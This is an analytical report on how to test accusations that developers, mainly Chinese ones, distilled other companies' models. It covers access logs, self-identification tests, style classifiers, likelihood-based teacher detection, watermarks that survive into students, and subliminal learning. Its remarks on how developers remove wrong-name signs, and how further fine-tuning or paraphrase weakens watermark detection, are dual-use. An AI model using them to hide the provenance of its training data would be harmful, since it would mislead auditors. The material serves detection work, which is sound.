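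Dates are the easiest part of an accusation to check. A teacher's outputs can help a student model only if the developer had them before training finished, so DeepSeek's traffic in July 2026 can't explain anything it released that spring. An analyst should ask the provider for daily request counts, the teacher's exact version and the share of requests that look like training data, then compare these records with the student's training dates.

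A lack of access records does little to prove that a developer didn't distil a foreign model. The developer may have bought transcripts from a reseller, downloaded a public dataset of another model's answers, or run an open-weight teacher on its own chips. In those cases the provider has nothing that identifies the developer, so any evidence has to come from the developer's files or the student model's behaviour.

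## Judging a model's self-identification and writing style

When a provider's records are missing or disputed, anyone with access to the suspected model can still test it without the developer's help, by asking it who made it and comparing its writing with that of possible teacher models. Both checks produced widely reported evidence against DeepSeek. But models that nobody suspects of distillation often show the same signs, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the suspected model compares with them.

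### Models that gave another model's name

DeepSeek-V3 attracted attention within days of its release because it often identified itself as ChatGPT. According to TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT*, V3 identified itself as OpenAI's GPT-4 model from 2023 and answered questions about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's. Neowin quotes AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who got "ChatGPT" in five of eight answers and "DeepSeek-V3" in the other three. With so few answers, the true rate of "ChatGPT" answers could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

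*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic attempt. It first circulated as *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*. One member of the team works at 01.AI, a Chinese developer that competes with some of the companies whose models the team tested. The identity test starts with 50 questions about a model's developer, partners, industry, technology and location. A program repeatedly rewrites the text around the questions to get past the model's trained answers. GPT-4o mini then compares each reply with a list of true facts about the model.

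The test produces three scores, each a share of all attempts. The loose score counts any reply that contradicts the facts. The strict score counts only replies in which the model claims to be another known model. The hard score also leaves out prompts that contained identity-related words, which may have suggested the answer. V3 scored 34% on loose, 25% on strict and 7% on hard, while R1 scored 44%, 29% and 5%. The drop from strict to hard suggests that identity-related words in the prompts led to many of the wrong names.

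Alibaba's Qwen-Max also had a strict score of 25%, and 32% of those replies involved Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies. A program had tuned the prompts to cause mistakes, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't predict what an ordinary user would see.

The most informative comparison is between base models and the same models after post-training. The table gives strict scores.

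| Model | Base version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Not reported | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not reported | 29% |

Before post-training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave another model's name more often than the finished DeepSeek V3 did. Lee and colleagues interpret the base models' high scores as a sign of more distillation, but a simpler explanation is that base models haven't yet learned their own names. V3's score may therefore mean only that DeepSeek put little effort into teaching V3 its name.

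### Innocent reasons for a wrong name

A base model continues a text with whatever its training data makes likely. By 2024 the web contained many ChatGPT transcripts, and DeepSeek acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3's training data included such text. "ChatGPT" was therefore a likely continuation after a question about which assistant was answering.

Exposure of this kind probably affects most developers. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to identify the source of a text from a list of model families. Apart from their own family's writing, the models were best at recognizing GPT's, which the researchers attribute to the amount of GPT output in everyone's training data. Accuracy was 33.8% for text from models released before the identifying model's training data ended and 14.9% for text from later ones. This gap fits their explanation, although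 they could not inspect the training data to confirm it.

US models also misidentify themselves. Neowin mentions that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. Training on Chinese web pages that discuss or quote Wenxin could explain this without any distillation by Google. A verifier who treated V3's answers as proof of distillation by DeepSeek would have to draw the same conclusion about Google.

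Prompts can also supply an identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked several models questions such as which version of Claude they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both readily answered that they were Claude 2.0. The researchers used the API, which leaves out the system prompt, the instructions that a company's website adds before the user's message. On OpenAI's website, those instructions apparently identify GPT-4o as ChatGPT.

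Adding one line to the system prompt was enough to change which name GPT-4o associated with itself. Lehr and colleagues gave the model a list of pronouns and asked it to write either "GPT" or "Claude" beside each one. It matched "GPT" with words such as "I" and "Claude" with words such as "they" 98.9% of the time when the system prompt called it ChatGPT, but only 0.1% of the time when the prompt called it Claude. A screenshot of a model claiming to be Claude is therefore weak evidence unless the whole prompt is visible, including any system prompt added by a reseller or hosting company.

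Training on public datasets of another model's outputs is a less innocent cause, because it is a form of distillation. UltraChat, for example, is a large collection of dialogues that ChatGPT generated. A model trained on it may pick up ChatGPT's name along with its style. But anyone can download UltraChat without an OpenAI account, so the wrong name can't support an accusation of fraudulent access.

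The analyst therefore needs a base rate. They should put the same neutral questions to the suspected model and to a range of models that nobody suspects of distillation, in the same languages, many times each, and without a system prompt. The suspected model's rate of naming another model is evidence of distillation only if it is well above theirs, and even then the analyst should check which names come up. Web text is a weaker explanation when a 2026 model identifies itself as an obscure or very recent model than when it identifies itself as ChatGPT.

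### How developers train the wrong name away

Post-training can remove the sign completely. In the table of strict scores, Qwen2.5 72B fell from 21.1% to zero. A developer can delete training examples that mention OpenAI or Anthropic, add a small set of examples with the right name, or put the name in the system prompt. These methods take little compute and don't remove whatever skills the model learned from its teacher.

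Microsoft's Phi-4 passed the test even though it is a known student. Lee and colleagues describe it as explicitly designed around distillation from GPT, yet it did not have the highest identity score. Most of its replies named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, as its developer. The test didn't count these as clear contradictions, and Lee and colleagues infer that Microsoft had deliberately curated the data about Phi-4's identity.

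Further questioning is unlikely to recover what the developer has removed. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that models have little special insight even into their own behaviour. A model also has no record of where its training examples came from, so a correct name is very weak evidence against distillation. Checking for a wrong name mostly catches careless developers, and the publicity about V3 gave all developers a reason to be more careful.

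### How a classifier learns a model's style

Style is harder to clean up than a name because it is spread across everything the model writes. *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's fingerprint as slight differences from other models in how often it uses particular words and grammatical forms. Models in the same family often share a fingerprint. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA resembles the 65-billion-parameter version.

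A classifier can learn a model's writing habits from labelled examples. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a neural network on 10,000 responses per model to predict which model had written each one, then tested it on the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

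To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the texts and trained it again on each altered version.

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

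Word choice is evidently a large part of the fingerprint. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the other models. Formatting also helps distinguish them, since ChatGPT bolded key points and added headings more often than Claude. But the fingerprint remains detectable after paraphrase and translation, so it must also include what a model mentions and in how much detail.

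The paraphrase result doesn't quite rule out that a developer could hide its teacher. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on paraphrased texts, the same kind of text they tested it on. They also paraphrased the finished models' answers, whereas a developer trying to hide the source would paraphrase the teacher's answers before training on them.

Student models inherit the style of their training data. In one study, fine-tuning base versions of Llama and Google's Gemma on the same dataset, UltraChat, reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance. In the reverse experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. One round of fine-tuning is thus enough to give a model another model's style. An analyst can't judge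 from the strength of the resemblance how much capability came with it.

### What happens when the true author is not an option

A classifier of this type can only choose among the models it was trained on. Sun and colleagues tested how this affects its answers by adding Phi-4 as a sixth model, training the classifier on five of the six models at a time, and having it label texts from the one left out. It labelled 82.8% of Grok's texts as ChatGPT's, and strongly tended to label Claude's and Gemini's the same way. Grok's result could partly reflect real distillation, because Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, but nobody seriously suggests that Claude and Gemini are copies of ChatGPT.

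Most of DeepSeek-V3's texts (76.0%) were attributed to Phi-4, and most of Phi-4's were attributed to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Microsoft and DeepSeek released the two models in the same month, so neither can plausibly have been the other's teacher. A common source is more likely, and GPT's output is the obvious candidate, whether it came from web text, public datasets or deliberate collection.

Lee and colleagues score similarity directly instead of forcing a choice. A judge model compares two models' answers to the same prompt in style, logic and content, and rates them from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar). With GPT-4o's August 2024 version as the reference, Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.74, V3 4.10, Qwen-Max 4.17 and an earlier GPT-4o 4.24. The scores for V3 and Qwen-Max look suspicious, but Phi-4, which is known to have been trained on GPT output, scored lower than both, at 4.05.

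The study's own results give a stronger reason to doubt that its similarity score measures distillation. On mathematics problems, R1's answers scored 4.68 against those of OpenAI's o1-preview, almost exactly the same as o1-mini's. The models that DeepSeek published as distilled from R1 scored only 3.24 to 3.78 against R1. If the score measured distillation, the evidence that R1 learned from o1-preview would be much stronger than the evidence that R1's known students learned from R1. More likely, two strong models often write similar solutions to the same problem. Lee and colleagues validated the score by fine-tuning a small Qwen model and found that its similarity rose with each pass, but they fine-tuned it on the evaluation data, so the result is little evidence of how a student would score on new questions.

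### Copyleaks and the 74% result

The best-known stylistic claim about DeepSeek comes from Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers on English text from four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. The system assigns a text to a family only when all three classifiers agree. On 200,000 new texts from those families, the classifiers disagreed about 1% of the time, and the system was almost always right about the rest.

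They then generated answers to 13,000 prompts with each of four models that the classifiers had never seen.

| Model | Classed as OpenAI's | Classed as another family's | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | About 0.1% | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | About 9%, nearly all Llama | 65% |
| Phi-4 | At most 0.7% | At most 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The result for R1 is striking, and it is stronger because the classifiers could withhold a verdict. They had been trained to distinguish four model families, none of them Chinese, and they usually labeled R1's writing as OpenAI's. The 74% is not the share of R1's training data that came from OpenAI, or the probability that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. When Sun and colleagues included V3 in training, their classifier distinguished it from GPT-4o 97.2% of the time.

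The other three models were supposed to show that the system normally leaves unfamiliar writing unattributed, but they are poor controls. The system attributed 26% of the texts from Mixtral, a model made by the French company Mistral, to OpenAI. Its false-positive rate was only about 0.05% on texts from the three other families in the classifiers' training data, so that rate doesn't carry over to models it hasn't seen. Grok-1 is also a poor control, because xAI released it as a base model that had never been trained to write like an assistant.

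The method also missed a known student, Phi-4. The classifiers could not place 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, although it learned from GPT's outputs. Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *Did DeepSeek-R1 Train on OpenAI's Model?*, reported the same figure under a headline about Phi-4's "99.3% Independence". Copyleaks's head of data science, Shai Nisan, told Windows Central that the similarity to OpenAI "wasn't found with other inspected models", which is hard to reconcile with Mixtral's 26%.

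All three of the paper's authors work for Copyleaks, and a dramatic finding about DeepSeek advertises the company's product. The paper doesn't specify which architectures or texts the classifiers used, so the test would be hard to repeat from its description. Readers can reasonably accept that R1 wrote like OpenAI's models in early 2025, but Bitton and colleagues say only that the resemblance raises questions about its causes.

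### Word-frequency family trees

Another approach builds a family tree of models from the words they overuse, without a classifier. Sam Paech, an independent developer who runs the EQ-Bench tests of AI writing, created a toolkit for this called slop-forensics ("slop" is slang for formulaic AI text). The program collects a large sample of each model's writing and lists the words and short phrases that the model uses far more often than people do. It then records each item as present or absent in each model, as a biologist might record inherited traits across species. Software designed for evolutionary trees then arranges the models in a tree that requires few gains and losses of these traits.

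Paech used this method on the May 2025 update of R1 and found that its characteristic words resembled those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He concluded that DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. The release dates are compatible with this. The US agencies' September 2026 advisory also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among DeepSeek's teachers, although the agencies may have relied partly on public analyses such as Paech's.

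A change in style between two versions of a model is better evidence than a resemblance at one moment. Web contamination can explain why the original R1 sounded like ChatGPT, because OpenAI's text dominated the AI writing on the web in early 2025, but it doesn't easily explain a sudden shift towards the style of a model that was only weeks old. But the software that builds the tree always finds a nearest relative, even for a model whose real teacher isn't in the sample. The tree also gives each model a single line of descent, though a model may have learned from many teachers. And two developers' models could come to use the same words unusually often because the developers bought similar writing data or rewarded similar prose.

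### Tests of models from 2026

The most useful recent test comes from Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They had 34 models from 11 companies each write about 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They then showed each text to other AI models and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

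The same three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two recent MiniMax models to GPT. Desai and colleagues consider these mistakes consistent with reports of distillation.

An attribution alone doesn't show distillation, because a detector that doesn't recognize a new model may default to a famous company. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and only 39% when it answered "OpenAI". Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of texts by the year-old Kimi K2 to Claude, almost as high a share as for K3. Desai and colleagues also tried DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a detector, and it attributed nearly every text to OpenAI or Anthropic and never identified DeepSeek's own models.

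Desai and colleagues therefore looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most open-weight models that the detectors mistook for Claude, these reasons included few of the traits that set Claude apart. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors' reasons included dry wit like Claude's. Opus 5.5's also included endings that return to the opening, and Argon's included spaces around dashes. These traits were far less common in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shifts, even after the team removed the dense style that recent models share.

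K3's style changed so quickly that web text is an unlikely cause. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the version before K3, but for none of K3's. Fable's knowledge ends in June 2026, a month before K3's release, which could explain part of the drop. This cutoff does less to explain why Claude's specific habits appeared in K3, just after the period in which Anthropic says Moonshot was saving exchanges with Claude for training.

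For other companies, style and access records don't match so well.

| Model | Style that the detectors found | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Claude | Over 23 million, May to July |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Claude | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| Qwen3.8 Max (August) | GPT | Over 151 million, May to July |
| MiniMax M3 (June) | GPT | Over 13 million, reported in February |

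Alibaba allegedly collected far more from Claude than anyone else, yet Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 detected little or no trace of Claude in Qwen3.8 Max's prose. Anthropic may have overestimated Alibaba's share, or Alibaba may have used the exchanges for other models. Training on code and reasoning traces may also leave little mark on stories and opinion pieces. If so, a test of prose could miss the kind of distillation that matters most for capability, and an analyst should also compare code and mathematical working.

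One member of the team works at Pangram Labs, which sells AI-text detection, and another works at Google DeepMind. Two of the three main detectors also belong to Anthropic, which accuses Moonshot and Z.ai. Google's detector gave the same results, though, and the team's statistical analysis is a check on all three.

The same data allow a rough check for Chinese influence on US models' writing, which the Chinese Commerce Ministry's counter-accusation would suggest. Fable 5.2 can recognize at least one Chinese style, as its results for Kimi K2.5 show, but it named the wrong company for only two of 973 texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, so these companies' leading models don't write like Chinese ones. The result doesn't rule out distillation limited to technical skills, and it doesn't cover the many smaller US companies that build on Chinese open-weight models.

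### How far one sign should move an analyst

Suppose that a fingerprint appears in 80% of models whose developers deliberately trained on a certain teacher's outputs, and in 30% of models whose developers did not. These percentages are illustrative, because none of these studies tested enough models with known histories to measure them. Bayes's rule gives the effect of finding the sign:

odds after = odds before × (0.80 / 0.30) = odds before × 2.7

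Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.20 / 0.70, or 0.29.

| Probability of distillation before the test | After a positive sign | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 91% | 53% |

A positive sign moves an undecided analyst from 50% to 73%, which is useful but far from proof. Negative results are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that distillers leave the sign in place. If distillers remove the sign from half of the models that would have shown it, it appears in only 40% of distilled models. A positive result then multiplies the odds of distillation by just 1.3, and a negative one by 0.86. These weaker factors are probably closer to the truth for self-identification, because distillers can easily remove it.

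The 30% rate among undistilled models matters even more. If it were only 2%, a positive result would multiply the odds of distillation by 40. An analyst can lower this rate by looking for a more specific sign than "sounds like GPT", such as a sudden shift towards one recent model that includes several of its unusual habits. K3's resemblance to Claude fits that description much better than R1's resemblance to OpenAI's models did.

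Two independent signs of this strength would together multiply the odds of distillation by 7.1. A wrong name and a borrowed style count for less than that, because both can come from the same web pages or the same public dataset. A stylistic result is better combined with a provider's access records, because errors in the two have different causes. Contaminated web text can affect a model's style but can't create fraudulent accounts, and misidentifying a reseller has no effect on how the model writes.

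## Testing statistically whether a model learned from a given teacher

A student model learns to predict its teacher's text, so it should assign higher probability to new text by the same teacher than an independently trained model does. Researchers have built several tests on this idea. These tests come with an estimated error rate, unlike asking a model about its identity and most comparisons of style.

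The usual measure of surprise is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to each token of a text. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the log-likelihood is −2.4, or −0.8 per token. A figure closer to zero means less surprise.

The auditor starts by assuming that the suspected model did not learn from the teacher. The p-value is the probability that such a model would score at least as high as the suspected one did. The false positive rate is the share of such models that the test flags. Both matter more when an auditor runs many tests. Testing one model from each of the six companies in the US agencies' September advisory against twelve teachers would take 72 comparisons, and a false positive rate of 2% would produce one or two false alarms even if no company had distilled anything.

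### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Raw log-likelihood is a poor guide, because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the suspect that had not yet learned from the teacher:

score = [log p(text | suspect) − log p(text | reference)] / number of tokens

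An auditor gives every candidate teacher the same prompts, scores the answers using the suspect model's token probabilities, and averages the scores for each teacher. The teacher with the highest average is the best match. Anyone can calculate the token probabilities if the suspect is an open-weight model, and the auditor needs only ordinary access to the teachers.

To test the method, the team fine-tuned four base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each time on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B or gpt-oss-120b). They kept the 19 students that improved on their base models and added a fourth candidate teacher, Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of them. The score identified the right teacher for all 19. Log-likelihood without a reference model was right for two of Llama's seven students and none of the other twelve. Out of ten candidates, the method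 also identified R1 as the teacher of the six students that DeepSeek published and of s1.1, a later version of s1 trained on R1's traces.

Some candidate always ranks first, even if the real teacher isn't on the list, so Rawat and colleagues added a stricter test based on the margin between the top two candidates. The margin has to be significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of prompts, and the same candidate has to rank first on both. They set the threshold using models with known histories and checked for false positives by removing the true teacher from the list.

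| Students tested | How the team set the threshold | Detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 students trained by the team | On other students of the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same 19 | On students of other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| 7 published students of R1 | On the other six | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

No false positives in 19 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 15%. The second row is more worrying for a real investigation, because an auditor who suspects distillation from Claude would need known students of Claude to set the threshold. Anthropic could train some, but it has a conflict of interest because it is also the accuser.

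The choice of text matters as much as the threshold. R1's students learned from its complete reasoning traces, and scoring only its final answers failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of them. Outsiders can't see the full reasoning of GPT or Claude, so they would have the same problem with a student trained on extracted traces, but OpenAI and Anthropic could generate full traces for the test. A student trained only on final answers may be harder to confirm. Llama 3.3 70B writes no separate reasoning trace, and all six students that the stricter test missed were Llama's.

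A provider can also reverse the comparison and measure how well its own model predicts the suspect's text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test for models that handle images as well as text. The test requires only text from the suspect, so it would suit a closed model, but it has to be calibrated. When Rawat and colleagues tried the reverse comparison without a reference model, it identified all of Llama's students, two of Qwen3-8B's six and none of gpt-oss-120b's.

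### Results for QwQ, R1 and gpt-oss

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to models with unknown histories. One team member works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and accuses DeepSeek of distillation, but not all of the results were convenient for OpenAI.

In the clearest result, DeepSeek's R1 was by far the best match for Alibaba's finished QwQ-32B, with QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference. DeepSeek released R1 between the preview in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025, so Alibaba could have trained on R1's outputs. If Alibaba did, the distillation was domestic, since both companies are Chinese.

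For R1 itself, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The team then looked for a habit peculiar to o1 and its successor o3, the frequent use of unusual Unicode symbols. They scored o1's text twice, once as written and once with each symbol replaced by a code, and measured how much the replacement worsened the score. The difference was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students they had trained on o1's outputs, at most 0.04 for models with no known link to o1, and 0.94 for R1.

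A difference more than twelve times as large as in known students probably reflects the choice of reference model more than distillation. The reference for R1 was a much older and smaller DeepSeek model. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with gpt-oss-20b, a much more closely related model. V3's base model would be a closer reference for R1, but it was already trained on web text that included answers from OpenAI's models, so using it might hide part of the signal.

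The same weakness produced an odd result for OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, whose best matches were R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview when GPT-2 XL was the reference. Rawat and colleagues call any conclusion about gpt-oss highly uncertain and note that o1's hidden reasoning may have lowered its rank. With poor reference models, the method can suggest distillation in either direction between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

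### Training shadow models for comparison

Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, replace the single reference model with two groups of "shadow models" that the auditor trains. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B, they trained 50 distilled shadows on reasoning traces that Qwen2.5-7B generated for 500 questions, and 50 independent shadows on the questions' reference answers. Each shadow's training set covered a random half of the questions.

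The auditor then measures how well the suspect predicts the teacher's reasoning on each question (gᵢ) and compares the result with both groups:

Λ = Σᵢ log [ P(gᵢ | distilled shadows) / P(gᵢ | independent shadows) ]

Each P comes from a bell curve fitted to one group's results on that question. A high total, Λ, means that the suspect behaves more like the distilled group. The p-value depends on how many independent shadows match it:

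p = (1 + number of independent shadows with Λ at least as high) / (50 + 1)

On a single question, a distilled model predicted the teacher better than an independent one only about 67% of the time, but the two groups' total scores over the whole set of questions did not overlap. At a significance level of 0.02, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. The level was 0.02 because the lowest p-value possible with 50 independent shadows is 1/51. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 shadows.

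Chen and Du mention cost as a limitation, but a government could probably afford the test. For a model of V3's size, training 100 shadow models for one pass each through a dataset as large as R1's (4.3 billion tokens) would take about 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, or 3% of V3's pre-training compute.

The test's assumptions are hard to satisfy. The audit questions must come from the suspect's own training data, so the provider must already have found the right queries in its access logs. The shadow models must also copy the suspect's base model and training procedure. Suspects trained on paraphrased versions of the teacher's reasoning fell into the gap between the two groups, but the test still flagged them at the 0.05 significance level.

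Another gap in the evidence matters more for the Chinese cases. The independent shadow models were trained on reference answers, not on another model's reasoning. A developer accused of distilling Claude might have distilled R1 instead, and the experiment doesn't show which group of shadow models the developer's model would then resemble. An auditor could find out by training a third group on R1's reasoning traces.

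### Finding which questions a model has seen

Token Probability Deviation looks for the questions in a student's training set, and doesn't need any text from the teacher. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, developed it to catch benchmark questions in distillation datasets. They noticed that a distilled model begins its answer to a familiar question with many tokens that it considers nearly certain. The score measures how far the first 300 tokens fall short of certainty:

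score = (1/E) × Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^0.6

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote, and E is the number of tokens with a probability below 1. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data. The exponent of 0.6 gives more weight to small shortfalls from 1, which helped the team find questions seen in training without many false positives.

The method worked best on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the s1 data. A seen question scored lower than an unseen one 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the method found 47% of the seen questions at a false positive rate of 1%. When the same model learned from R1's longer traces, the 92% fell to 65%. Detection was also weaker after fewer passes through the data. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the s1 data, a seen question scored lower 86% of the time after five passes and 58% after three.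 DeepSeek made only two or three passes when it distilled R1, so the method might find little in the resulting models.

The score alone can't identify the teacher, since a developer could have put the same question to Claude, R1 or a mathematician. It is more useful alongside access logs. If the best-case rates held, an auditor who tested 1,000 unusual prompts from the suspect accounts would expect about 470 hits from a model trained on all of them, and about 10 from a model that had seen none. The developer would need to have written the prompts itself, because public questions could have reached the model in many ways.

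### Watermarks that survive into students

The remaining tests work only if the teacher's owner prepares for them before anyone collects the outputs. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" covering, for example, a quarter of the vocabulary. The model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

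Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that students pick up a faint version of the teacher's watermark, an effect they call radioactivity. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 million tokens, only 5% of them watermarked. The effect was too weak to show up reliably in ordinary outputs, so they fed watermarked text from the teacher through the student and checked which token it predicted at each position. This test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵.

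Detecting such a weak pattern takes a lot of text. If a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list, a model that did not learn from the teacher should pick green tokens 25% of the time. Over a million separate predictions, chance typically moves that share by only 0.04 percentage points. A student that picks them 25.2% of the time would therefore be more than four and a half standard deviations above the expected share, which would happen by chance about twice in a million tests.

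Stronger watermarks are easier to detect in students but can lower the quality of the teacher's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss of quality by favouring green tokens to which a small stand-in for the student already assigns a high probability, since a student learns those more easily. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics problems, the method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. The student's developer may not notice anything wrong with the data. In experiments for *TextSeal* (2026), a watermark designed to survive distillation, students trained on watermarked traces scored 81.0% on the same kind of problem, compared with 78.8% for students trained on unmarked ones.

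A closed model gives the auditor only text. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, address this case in four steps:

1. Collect about a million tokens of the suspect's answers.
2. Calculate how a small "probe" model would have to change its parameters to make those answers more likely.
3. Do the same for answers that the teacher wrote with the real key, and for answers it wrote with 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used for customers.
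4. Remove the changes that unrelated models have in common, and rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their changes match the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is one random key among a thousand, so it ranks first in one test in a thousand on average. The auditor can establish this rate without a collection of comparable innocent models, which is a major advantage over the other tests.

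Chang and colleagues at Meta trained 1,200 students with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they detected 79% of students when the watermark depended on a window of one token, and 45% when the window was three tokens. The earlier text-only method detected 29% and 1.3%. Even at the 45% rate, a positive result would multiply the odds of exposure by 450, compared with 2.7 for a stylistic sign in the illustrative calculation. A negative result would lower the odds by only about half.

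Those odds hold only under favourable conditions. Detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's fine-tuning examples carried the watermark. It also worked mainly in the subject the student had learned from the teacher, so an auditor who used coding problems to test a student that had learned mathematics would find almost nothing. Further fine-tuning on ordinary reasoning traces, which a developer might do without meaning to hide anything, reduced detection to chance and slightly improved the student. The watermark was still detectable in the student's weights after this, but that test used the exact traces the student had trained on.

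A teacher can also influence a student without supplying any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only grades the student's answers, and its scores slightly favour certain answer forms and solution strategies. The student picks up those preferences, and they remain detectable after further training. This could help investigate the allegation that Chinese developers used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, since tests for copied text might miss that use.

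### Claude's new watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic gives compliance with the EU's AI Act as the reason and doesn't mention distillation. But Chang and colleagues tested SynthID on a 3-billion-parameter student and, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, detected 78% of the copies they trained, even with the three-token window.

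The watermark came too late to test the main accusations. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company includes the watermark at launch in models released in the EU from August 2, 2026, and is gradually adding it to older models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so the watermark can't help explain why K3 writes like Claude. The watermark will also be weaker in code, which allows less choice of words, and coding was one of the main skills the accused companies allegedly wanted.

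Only someone with the key can run the test, so the accuser would again be running it. Anthropic could avoid this by depositing the key with a neutral body before the test. That body could then mix it with decoy keys and give them all to an examiner who doesn't know which is real.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, and called this subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes began to favour cats too. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

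This effect is unlikely to help a provider that gives its model a harmless quirk and later looks for the quirk in suspected foreign students. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between independently initialized models. They attribute this to the shared starting parameters, which cause a student that imitates the teacher's outputs to change its parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's. Foreign distillation rarely involves a shared base model. In the Shanghai example, the teacher was OpenAI's o1 and the student was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

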